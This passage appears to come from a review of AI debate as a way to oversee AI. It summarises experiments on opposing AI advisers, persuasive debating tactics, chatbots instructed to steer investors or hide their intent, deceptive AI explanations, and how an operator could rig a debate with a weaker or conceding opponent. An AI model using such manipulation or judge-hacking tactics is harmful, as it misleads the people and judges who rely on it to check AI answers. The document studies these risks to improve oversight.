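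Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a good sign, because accuracy would have fallen if people had only become more suspicious of right predictions. But it is also evidence that dissent led people to reject more of the right predictions. For example, if dissent lowered over-reliance by 15 percentage points, accuracy should have risen by six points, because eight of the 20 predictions were wrong. If accuracy did not rise at all, people must have accepted right predictions ten points less often. The actual drop may have been smaller, since the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

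People who saw the second model's case also reported the least trust in the AI predictions. A few said they had followed whichever side had more highlighted text, which is a poor way to choose between two models. The reviews were unusually hard for the main model, and seeing its explanation did not make people more likely to accept its mistakes than seeing its prediction alone. An opposing case might help more where a single explanation does more harm, and might do more harm itself where the main model is right more often.

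Recchia and colleagues found the most encouraging result. In their experiment, 192 people first guessed the answers alone and were right 55% of the time. Half then read the model's arguments for both answers, and everyone questioned the model freely before answering again.

People who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger. They were significantly more accurate on problems that the model got wrong, and the researchers found no loss of accuracy on those it got right. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of problems that the model got wrong, people who had read the arguments solved about 16 more of every hundred such problems than the others did.

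This is the only one of the three experiments that points to less over-reliance with no apparent downside. But the researchers had not planned to test accuracy separately on problems the model got wrong, and each person saw only one such problem. People who had read the arguments also had Brier scores about 14% worse than those who had not. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people who had not read the arguments were more confident in the model's answers, which were usually right.

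One possible reason for the better result is that people could question the model. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone found the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 40 of them, the person drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, though it had earlier chosen the wrong one. Both kinds of success would be unlikely with a model that consistently defended a wrong answer.

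### Second opinions without reasons

Disagreement can change people's minds even without an argument. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's predictions, which were correct for 15 of the reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgment of each review. These second opinions agreed with the model 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

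Compared with people who saw only the model's prediction, all three groups accepted fewer wrong predictions and rejected more right ones. Both effects tended to be larger when the second opinion disagreed more often. Measured in standard deviations, acceptance of wrong predictions fell about twice as much as acceptance of right ones. But the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the losses roughly cancelled out the gains, and accuracy did not change significantly.

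Lu and colleagues also made estimates for individual reviews, which imply the chances below that a typical participant would accept the model's prediction on a typical review. The second opinions come from the people who agreed with the model most often overall.

| Model's prediction | No second opinion | Second opinion disagrees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 67% | −20 points |
| Wrong | 79% | 55% | −24 points |

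Disagreement made people almost as likely to drop a right prediction as a wrong one. This is a concern for debate, because an opposing debater disagrees every time. If these second opinions had disagreed on every review, accuracy would have fallen by about nine points at the rates in the table, or by about three points with the people who agreed least often. Real debaters give reasons, which may help people judge whether a disagreement deserves attention. But these participants could also use the whole review to judge that.

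In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told participants that the second opinion came from either another person or another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference. Two of the four groups that received a second opinion were significantly less accurate than people who received none, so always showing a second opinion can make decisions worse.

The third experiment, with 336 people, made second opinions available only on request. The same trade-off appeared across everyone who had this option. But when the second opinions usually agreed with the model, people who asked for one accepted fewer wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones. People chose for themselves whether to ask, so the researchers compared them with similar people who had seen no second opinions, and this matching may miss differences between the groups. Still, offering an opponent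 on request could be an easy way to keep some of the benefit, if people tend to ask when the adviser is wrong.

### Panels of advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each participant answered 50 questions, once before seeing the advice and again afterward. Every adviser was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation, but the advisers made mistakes on different questions.

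Three advisers led to higher accuracy than one on income (73.7% vs. 70.6%) and dating (68% vs. 64%), but there was no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The researchers also looked at questions where most of the advisers gave a different answer from the person's first one. They measured how often people switched when the majority was right, and how often they kept their own answer when the majority was wrong. The figures below are for panels of three.

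| Task | Switched to right advice, advisers unanimous | Switched to right advice, one dissenter | Kept own right answer, advisers unanimous | Kept own right answer, one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one adviser dissented, people were much better on every task at keeping their own right answers but much worse at taking good advice. Their final answers on these disputed questions were right six to nine percentage points less often with a dissenter than without one, although the difference was statistically significant only on the income task. But the researchers did not assign dissent at random. Unanimous advisers were more likely to be right, so people had good reason to follow them more readily.

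When three advisers choose their own answers, a judge can take agreement as a sign that the answer is safe and disagreement as a sign that it needs checking. Agents assigned opposite sides in a debate disagree on easy and hard questions alike, so the judge can't use their disagreement to tell which answers need checking.

These panels came closest to a debate when three advisers opposed two, although the advisers, unlike debaters, did not answer one another's arguments. After such splits, people were no more accurate than before they saw the advice, and their confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks. When four advisers agreed and one dissented, people became more accurate on all three tasks. The three-to-two split seems to have left people without a clear signal.

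### Debates that come with a verdict

AI agents can also debate each other first and then show a person the result. *Beyond Detection*, by Han, Ma and colleagues, describes ED2D, a system that does this for claims in the news. One team of AI agents argues that a claim is true and another that it is false, and both can use evidence from Wikipedia. AI judges then decide which side won. The person sees the judges' verdict along with the debate, so ED2D is an ordinary adviser that gives a debate as its reasons.

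The researchers tested ED2D on 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had examined in the first half of 2025. It was right about 78% of them. In the experiment, 200 people in groups of 25 each judged ten true and ten false claims. Half the people saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other half saw claims that it had got wrong. The researchers warned everyone that some of the explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable.

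The figures below average the results for true and false claims. The last column weights them to show what would happen if people saw right and wrong verdicts as often as ED2D produced them.

| What people saw | Right when ED2D was right | Right when ED2D was wrong | Right overall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 65.5% | 64.2% | 65% |
| ED2D's debate and verdict | 80.8% | 47.0% | 73% |
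| The Snopes fact-check | 87.2% | 82.0% | 86% |
| Both | 90.2% | 71.8% | 86% |

When ED2D was right, it improved people's accuracy by 15 points, although the professional fact-checks helped more. When it was wrong, people did 17 points worse than with no help. Reading the arguments on both sides was not enough to protect them from a wrong verdict. Si and colleagues found the same pattern of over-reliance with a single explanation.

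Adding ED2D to a fact-check also had no overall benefit. It raised accuracy by three points when the two agreed and lowered it by ten when they conflicted, and at ED2D's level of reliability these effects cancel out. A good fact-check did help many people reject a wrong ED2D verdict. But someone who already has a reliable source may gain nothing from adding a less reliable opponent.

Reading the debates may have helped people judge later claims on their own. When participants then judged ten new claims without help, those who had seen ED2D's debates were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who had seen only claims. This test included only people for whom ED2D had always been right, so it is unclear what those who had seen its mistakes would have learned.

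The experiment shows that a wrong verdict can still do harm when it comes with a debate. But because no group saw ED2D's verdict with an ordinary explanation, we can't tell whether the debate made the verdict more or less convincing. An organiser who wants people to weigh the arguments themselves should at least consider leaving out the verdict.

### When opposition is worth the cost

Five of these experiments compared advice with and without some form of opposition. The table shows what happened to each side of the trade-off.

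| Experiment | Form of opposition | Over-reliance | Useful reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Explanations for both answers | Fell | Probably fell | No better than with Wikipedia paragraphs |
| Reingold and colleagues | A second model's opposite prediction and evidence | Fell | Probably fell | No significant change |
| Recchia and colleagues | Arguments for both answers, then questions | Fell | No loss found | 4 points higher, not significant |
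| Lu and colleagues, first experiment | Another person's verdict, without reasons | Fell | Fell | No significant change |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, three advisers | One dissenting adviser | Fell | Fell | 6 to 9 points lower on disputed questions, significant on one task |

Over-reliance fell in every experiment, which is good evidence that opposition makes people less likely to accept wrong answers. But opposition usually made them less likely to accept right ones too, and there was no significant overall gain in any experiment. Kenton and colleagues' open debates with AI judges showed a similar pattern.

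The same trade-off appears without opposing agents. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice: a warning to check it, highlighting of the words the model was least sure of, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Across 400 people, these measures tended to reduce useful reliance along with over-reliance. Only the warning improved people's ability to choose between the model's answer and their own, and only on logic questions. Tests of debate should therefore include a simple warning for comparison, since it takes far less effort to provide and may have some of the same benefits.

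Accuracy counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, but one often does more harm than the other. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by more than nine points for each point of useful reliance lost before accuracy improves. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, over-reliance has to fall by only a little more than 0.9 points to reduce total harm. Two opposing agents could then be worthwhile even if they made people slightly less accurate. This might apply to deciding whether to approve a drug that could be dangerous, if wrongly refusing it would mean only a short delay for another check, but not if the delay were just as dangerous.

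The organiser also has to choose when to bring in an opponent. An opponent that appears on every question casts doubt on all the adviser's right answers, which does more harm when the adviser is usually right. It may be better to bring one in only when the person asks, or when a second model, free to choose its own answer, disagrees with the adviser. The two hotel-review models disagreed on only one review in ten, so if disagreement were the trigger, a person would have had to weigh opposing cases only for those reviews. Relying on disagreement would not help when both models made the same mistake.

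None of these experiments tested a full debate, with replies, against an ordinary adviser on the same questions. Replies could improve the trade-off if a debater with the right answer can rebut the case against it, as seems to have happened in the COVID-19 experiment, where debates helped judges keep their right answers. To test this, an organiser could give one group of judges the adviser's answer and reasons and another group a debate, using questions with known answers. The organiser should report results separately for questions the adviser gets right and wrong, and compare them with the accuracy of accepting every answer the adviser gives.

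## Testing whether a persuasive tactic survives an opponent

The organiser of a debate relies on each debater to expose the other's persuasive tactics, such as padding a case or describing ordinary facts in jargon. Comparing a debate with an ordinary adviser can't show whether this happens, because the two arrangements differ in many ways. A more direct test is to change how one side presents its case, keep the evidence the same, and measure whether the judge's decisions shift towards that side. Liu and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026. Its result is easier to interpret alongside how well AI persuaders do when they have no opponent.

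### How far one AI persuader moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders on British political questions. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group talked to an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

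Compared with the control group, people who talked to an AI model moved about 13 points towards the policy, and people who talked to an elite debater moved about 8. Much of the difference came from the length and speed of the AI models' replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI models to human length and speed, the models' effect fell by about four points, to the level of debaters who had practised against AI.

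The restricted models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Groups of persuaders that made more claims moved people more, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Equal length limits should therefore make an AI debater less persuasive, but the restricted models still moved people by nearly ten points, and a limit doesn't stop a debater from making false claims.

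The effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Persuasion may also be much weaker outside surveys. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot platform as they liked. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted their views on a universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers say this is because persuasive conversations rarely arise naturally. But a debate judge has to read the arguments and usually decides straight away, so the larger, immediate effects are more relevant.

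Political views have no agreed right answer, so these results don't show how often a persuader leads people into a mistake. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice that does have one. Investors first decided how much to pay into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that followed the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. Because the index was the same, the final value was proportional to

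(payment − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee)

Someone who paid in 45 units each time did better with Fund A (43 × 0.91 = 39.1) than with Fund B (39 × 0.97 = 37.8). Someone who paid in 100 did better with Fund B (91.2) than with Fund A (89.2). So each investor had a better choice whatever the index did, although the fees made the choice look like a trade-off.

Some investors chose a fund alone. Others first consulted an adviser. The adviser was either a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, told to promote a randomly selected fund, or another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. Each percentage given below for an adviser comes from about 300 investors.

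| Who advised the investor | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| A chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by about 24 percentage points or lowered it by about 29, depending only on its instructions. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. Investors knew the bank could gain from their choice, but not which fund would benefit it, so the disclosure gave them little to act on.

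A persuader's effect comes from both its recommendation and the reasons it gives. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in an experiment with 589 people. Participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label calling the statement true or false, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

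A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions, so most of the effect came from the label. People found explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because an opponent could point out such a gap to judges who would otherwise miss it. But GPT-3 wrote these explanations, and faulty explanations from today's far stronger models may be harder to recognise.

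### Four tactics in four detective stories

None of these experiments gave people an opposing case to read. Liu and colleagues did, using the necklace mystery and three others, about a missing quarterback, a missing briefcase and a stolen school trophy. For each story, they had an AI model write a neutral debate between an accuser of the real culprit and an accuser of an innocent suspect. They then had one side's argument and rebuttal rewritten with one of four tactics:

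- Anchoring: the debater picks one fact or interpretation from early in the debate and keeps measuring everything else against it.
- Fallacies: the debater uses one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical language.
- Length: the debater makes a longer case, with an extra reason and extra facts.

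Each tactic appeared on each side of each story in two versions, which together with the neutral debates gave

4 stories × (1 neutral debate + 4 tactics × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

The 369 judges had not read the stories. Each read one debate, chose a suspect and earned an extra 50 cents if the choice was right. Seventy-two judges read a neutral debate, and 297 read one with a tactic.

### What a side shift of 8.6 points means

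The tactics moved judges towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. To show what this measures, the table compares what the judges did with a simple case in which judges of a neutral debate would split evenly. A is the side that speaks first, and B is the other.

| Which side used the tactic | Choosing A, if neutral judges split 50/50 | Choosing A in the experiment |
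|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 70.8% |
| A | 58.6% | 66.9% |
| B | 41.4% | 49.7% |

The side shift is half the difference between the last two rows:

side shift = ½ × (share choosing A when A uses the tactic − share choosing A when B uses it)

This comes to 8.6 points in both columns. In the simple case, the side with the tactic wins 58.6% of verdicts and its opponent wins 41.4%, a gap of about 17 points.

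As in the invented example earlier, average accuracy does not show the effect. Judges were right about 51% of the time with or without tactics. Accuracy this low also means many judges had little idea who was guilty. Presentation may have less influence on judges who can see that the evidence favours one suspect.

Judges chose A slightly less often when A used a tactic (66.9%) than in the neutral debates, where neither side used one (70.8%). They chose B 21 points more often when B used a tactic than in the neutral debates. This imbalance may be due to chance, because with only 72 judges, the true neutral figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 81%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that verdicts depend on which side uses a tactic, but weaker evidence about how much a debater gains by using one instead of speaking plainly.

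No single tactic had a statistically significant effect.

| Tactic | Judges | Side shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The estimates are similar, and each comes from about a quarter of the judges, so the experiment could easily have missed real effects of this size. It gives no reason to think one tactic is more dangerous than another.

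Length had the largest estimate, but the longer cases also contained an additional reason and the facts behind it, and a judge may reasonably find two reasons more convincing than one. The other three tactics average about eight points, so the overall result does not seem to depend on length alone, though the paper does not test those three as a group.

There were also only four stories. The interval from 2.9 to 14.2 accounts for the limited number of judges but not for how much the effect might vary between stories, so the range for a new dispute should be wider.

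### What the opponent could not answer

The opponent in this experiment never saw the persuasive tactic, although debate is supposed to protect judges by letting an opponent reply. Liu and colleagues regenerated only the turns of the side using the tactic and kept the opponent's turns unchanged from the neutral debate. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the neutral version of the case, which the judge never read. Even in the neutral debates, the rebuttals answered a summary of the other side's accusation instead of its words.

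In the necklace mystery, suppose that Barrow's accuser calls his large pockets "a concealment capability consistent with the loss". Duncan's accuser could still say that Barrow's coat was in the closet, if that was in her original rebuttal, but she could not tell the judge that the impressive phrase only means big pockets. She also could not point out a new fallacy or answer an extra reason that her rebuttal did not cover.

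Keeping the opponent's words fixed meant that any difference between two versions had to come from the rewritten side. But it also removed the main defence that debate offers, which is the opponent's chance to answer. The experiment shows that a tactic can work on judges who also read an opposing case, but not whether it still works when the opponent can respond to it.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues also doesn't show whether the opposing case made any difference, because no group of judges heard only one side. Without an opponent, the tactics might have moved these judges by 15 points, or by five. Effects measured in studies of unopposed persuaders aren't a suitable comparison. The chatbot in the investment experiment changed choices by 24 to 29 points, but that was the effect of its whole case. Liu and colleagues measured only how much a change of presentation added to a case that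 the judges would have read anyway.

### Debates that had already moved an AI judge

The researchers also screened the debates before showing them to people by having six AI models judge each one. A debate with a tactic passed if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the tactic and none changed the other way. If it failed, the researchers regenerated it. In the trophy story, for example, five of the six models identified the thief after the neutral debate, but none did after one version in which the other side used jargon.

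An AI judge also scored each side on qualities such as clarity, evidence and reasoning, and both sides had to reach 27 points out of 30. This threshold probably kept out clumsy fallacies and jargon nobody could follow.

The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of what a debater can gain when somebody searches for wording that works. A debater that used jargon out of habit might gain less. The screening wasn't very strict, though, since it required only one model to change one verdict, which could sometimes happen by chance. People did not judge any of the rejected debates, so it is unclear how much difference the screening made.

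The screened debates may be more relevant to training, because training also keeps whatever wins. People moved in the same direction as the AI judges used for screening, so a debater that learned judge hacking against an AI judge might learn tactics that also work on people.

### Speaking order and the choice of story

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the neutral debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. The gap could be due to speaking order, to the stories or to both, because that side always spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and always second in those about the briefcase and the trophy. If speaking order caused the gap, it would be a bigger problem than the tactics.

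Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy ranged from 72% for the quarterback story to 29% for the briefcase story. But the two stories in which the true side spoke second were not obviously harder. Readers of the full mysteries had earlier voted on the suspects' guilt on the website that published them. Of the guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 86% and 58% in the two where it spoke second.

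These votes are only weak evidence that order mattered. The judges read the debates instead of the stories, and a mystery that is easy to solve from the story can be hard to judge from the debate if the accuser leaves out the best clue. The researchers would have to run each debate in both orders to settle the question.

The side shift does not have this problem, because each tactic appeared equally often on both sides of every story. But speaking order does affect how often the side using a tactic wins. Judges chose that side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

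### Whether judges notice a tactic

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed any biased debating behaviour, meaning features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. Of those who had read a debate with a tactic, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read a neutral debate, so a judge's impression of bias was barely useful as a sign that a tactic was present.

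Of the 297 judges who had read a debate with a tactic, 88 (30%) named the side that had used it and 33 (11%) also identified the kind of tactic. Some of the 88 probably guessed correctly by chance. If all 164 judges who reported bias had blamed a side at random, about 82 would have picked the right one. The number of lucky guesses was probably lower, because judges could also answer "both", "neither" or "not sure".

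Judges who correctly named the biased debater had chosen that debater in their verdict 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014). A judge unaffected by the tactics would choose the debater using them about half the time on average, so noticing a tactic may have cancelled its effect. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid prompting judges to look for it. A judge who had just decided against a debater had a reason to call that debater biased, even without noticing anything during the debate, so the result can't show whether judges noticed the bias before they decided.

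Judges who correctly named the side using a tactic were no more accurate (52%) than the others (51%). This is expected when the true side uses tactics as often as the false side. A judge who turns against whoever uses jargon will reject many true answers. Noticing a tactic helps a judge reach an impartial verdict only if the judge then ignores the presentation instead of punishing it. Tactics would also be a clue to the truth if debaters with false answers used them more often, but this experiment could not test that.

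Nothing in the judges' backgrounds reliably protected them. Judges who said they were familiar with a tactic sided with the debater using it as often as those who were not, and experience of judging debates did not consistently help. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right more often, mostly in the necklace story, but still sided with the debater using the tactic 69% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest prompting judges to check the evidence behind each argument, but did not test this.

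People also find it hard to notice what a chatbot is promoting. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Only about 18% of the products that people later named as promoted were actually sponsored. This figure fell to 9.5% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent and rose to 35.1% when there were explicit sponsorship labels.

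### What naming the tactic might do

Judges who rarely notice a tactic themselves might still resist it if somebody points it out. The closest evidence comes from a disclosure experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Before the conversation, one group saw no notice, another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions. Those instructions included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to conceal its goal.

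| What people saw first | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI system. Revealing the instructions halved the effect. People who saw the instructions also reported arguing back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

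This suggests that a specific warning can work where a vague one fails, which would also explain why disclosing the bank's interest did not protect investors. But the result may not carry over fully to debate. A judge there already knows that each side is trying to win, so only the information about how they persuade would be new, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test that separately. Half of the chatbot's persuasive effect also remained despite the warning, though some of that may have come from good arguments, which a warning should not weaken.

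The warning would also come from a less neutral source. The researchers quoted the chatbot's real instructions and had no stake in the policy, but an opposing debater wants to win, and judges may discount its warnings for that reason. A debater could also try to persuade the judge by accusing an honest opponent of manipulation. Such an accusation might easily succeed, since about half of the judges in neutral debates thought they saw bias when there was no tactic.

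### The missing experiment

An experiment that settles whether tactics survive an opponent needs three arrangements, each with a plain and a manipulative version of the same case:

- One agent argues for an answer and nobody replies.
- Two agents argue, and the opponent may dispute facts and conclusions but may not comment on how the other side presents its case.
- Two agents argue, and the opponent may say anything, including that the other side is using a tactic.

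In both debates, the opponent has to reply after reading the version that the judge will see. The tactic should come early enough for the opponent to answer it, so it can't be in the final speech. The true side should use the tactic as often as the false side. The side shifts below are invented to show how the results would separate the possible explanations.

| One agent | Opponent may not name the tactic | Opponent may name the tactic | What it would mean |
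|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 12 points | 12 points | An opponent gives no protection |
| 12 points | 4 points | 4 points | Hearing and answering the opposing case is enough |
| 12 points | 12 points | 4 points | The opponent has to name the tactic |
| 4 points | 12 points | 12 points | The tactic works better in a debate |

The last pattern could occur if two conflicting cases left judges so uncertain that they relied on style. It could also be an illusion, because a single agent may already persuade 85% of judges with a plain case, which leaves a tactic little room to improve the result. Liu and colleagues estimate that using a tactic multiplied the odds of a judge choosing that side by 1.44. That multiplier would raise a 50% share to 59%, but an 85% share only to 89%. Researchers should therefore compare changes in odds as well as in percentage points, or choose disputes in which a plain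 case wins about as often with one agent as with two.

Judges in all three arrangements should also start with the same neutral summary of the facts on both sides. Otherwise, an opponent that only supplied a missing fact might seem to have weakened the tactic. For the same reason, the longer version of a case should repeat or elaborate on its reasons without adding new ones.

To fix the problems with the detective stories, the researchers should also use many disputes instead of four and run each in both speaking orders. They should include unscreened tactics alongside tactics selected by testing them on an AI judge, to measure how much a deliberate search adds. In some of the plain debates, the opponent should falsely accuse the other side of manipulation. If judges believe false accusations as readily as true ones, letting debaters name tactics could do more harm than good.

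The researchers could test whether noticing a tactic protects judges by asking half of them about it before the verdict and half afterwards. A difference between the two groups' verdicts would show that being asked to look for tactics changes decisions. Another group could judge debates in which both sides use the same tactic, which training might produce if the tactic wins. If the two uses cancel out, these judges should be about as accurate as those who read two cases that don't use the tactic.

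Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing one. When roughly half of the judges choose each side and each judge decides one debate, the side shift in a debate has a standard error of about

50 / √n percentage points

where n is the number of judges who read a version with a tactic. With 297 judges this gives 2.9 points, in line with the published interval. Suppose that naming the tactic removed a side shift of 8.6 points completely. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the researchers would need about 530 judges for each of the two kinds of debate. If naming the tactic only halved the shift, they would need about 2,100 for each.

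The arrangement with one agent needs about four times as many judges for the same precision, because researchers can measure its side shift only by comparing a manipulative version with a plain one. Having each judge decide several disputes would reduce the number of judges needed, but they might learn to recognise the tactics. An organiser with fewer judges could start with the most concerning tactic and test only whether an opponent does better when allowed to name it.

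## Checking that the two sides are really opposed and evenly matched

A debate protects the judge only if the opponent is trying to win and is able to. Often one company or person runs both agents, writes the question, picks the two answers, and chooses a model and instructions for each side. These choices can decide the verdict even if every sentence in the debate is true.

### How a fair-looking debate can mislead

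Suppose a family's boiler stops working, and a heating company's website offers them a debate about what to buy. One agent argues for a new gas boiler at £2,500, and the other for a heat pump at £9,000. They argue about running costs, noise and reliability, and all their figures are correct. But the old boiler only needs a new valve, which an engineer could fit for £200. Neither agent mentions this, because it would defeat both their arguments. The family could weigh the arguments perfectly and still spend at least £2,300 more than they need to.

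Now suppose the company does offer repair as one of the two answers, but would rather sell a boiler. It gains if the agent arguing for repair does badly, so it could build that agent on a weaker model or tell it to keep its answers short. The agent truthfully says that a repair is cheaper. But when its opponent replies that old boilers often break down again, it doesn't mention that the new valve comes with a guarantee or ask how old the boiler is. The family sees two polite, truthful agents and concludes that there isn't much to say for repair.

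An operator could also run the same debate several times and show only the version it likes best. If its preferred answer wins half the time, five runs give a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of at least one win.

### Using extra agents to persuade

These examples show what an operator could do, and experiments with people suggest that staging a conversation between agents can change their opinions. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of chatbots, so extra chatbots added no evidence. When three chatbots disagreed with participants, the participants moved towards the chatbots' view by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With one chatbot, they moved 0.16 points away. Five chatbots did not produce a larger shift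 than three.

The effect doesn't depend on modern AI. *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech* (Lee and Nass, 2004) describes an experiment with 40 people who heard five positive reviews of a book. People liked the book more when five synthetic voices read the reviews than when one voice read them all.

Agents can also talk to each other while the person watches. Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues (2018), in *Is Two Better than One?*, asked 209 people how likely they were to watch some invented films, on a scale from 1 to 5. Animated characters then recommended the film each person had rated lowest. Ratings rose by 0.29 points when one character made the case, by 0.41 when two shared the arguments, and by 0.60 when people watched one character persuade another.

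The differences between these three arrangements were not significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that watching an agent give in is especially persuasive. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, since people tend to give less extreme ratings when they re-rate something they first rated very low. People may like the format, though. Of those who saw a single character, 39% said they would have preferred several with different perspectives.

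Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested an agent that gives in more directly. They recruited 480 people in Japan, 120 for each of four groups, to chat with an AI persuader about healthy eating. In three groups, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation as another person to persuade. Yuu was sceptical at first. In two of these groups it changed its mind on the third of five turns, and in the other it stayed sceptical throughout. Some participants also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

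The researchers measured attitudes on a five-point scale before and after. The differences they report between groups imply the following effects of adding Yuu.

| What Yuu did | Attitude change, compared with the persuader alone |
|---|---|
| Chatted first, then gave in | +0.27 points (not significant) |
| Gave in, with no chat first | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| Chatted first, then held out | −0.36 points (significant) |

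Among people who had chatted with Yuu, attitudes moved 0.63 points more when it gave in than when it held out. But the experiment does not establish that an agent that gives in shifts attitudes more than having no second agent. The clearest result is encouraging for debate, because one agent that stayed unconvinced made the persuader less effective. It also means an operator has something to gain by making the opponent concede.

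Lee and Lee (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* that concessions can raise confidence too. Their 127 participants each discussed a factual claim and a question of values with three AI agents. In one group, a single agent disagreed with the participant throughout while the other two agreed. In another, the two supporters switched sides one after the other. On factual claims, people who saw the supporters switch ended up about 0.8 standard deviations more confident than those who faced one steady dissenter. But some participants found the unexplained switching suspicious.

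Lee and Lee also warn, though they did not test this, that an operator could appear balanced while presenting extreme counter-arguments to make people cling more firmly to what they already believe. The extra agents in all of these experiments were fellow persuaders, listeners or members of a group, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much a debater's staged concession would sway a judge.

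### When one debater is stronger, or believes its own case

There is more direct evidence about unequal debaters, but it comes from AI judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four models debate 145 questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then had to choose one of two positions.

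When both sides wrote at the same time, the researchers had each model argue both positions and swapped the order in which the judge read the arguments. OpenAI's o3 still won 80% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. An operator would therefore gain an advantage by having o3 argue for the answer they wanted to promote.

That advantage is probably much smaller on a typical question. For the average question, 84.5% of the judge's verdicts favored the same position, whichever models were debating. The researchers' significance tests exclude ties and use only 185 results, although six pairs of models debating 145 questions make 870 combinations. The win rates therefore seem to reflect mainly the questions where the choice of debater mattered.

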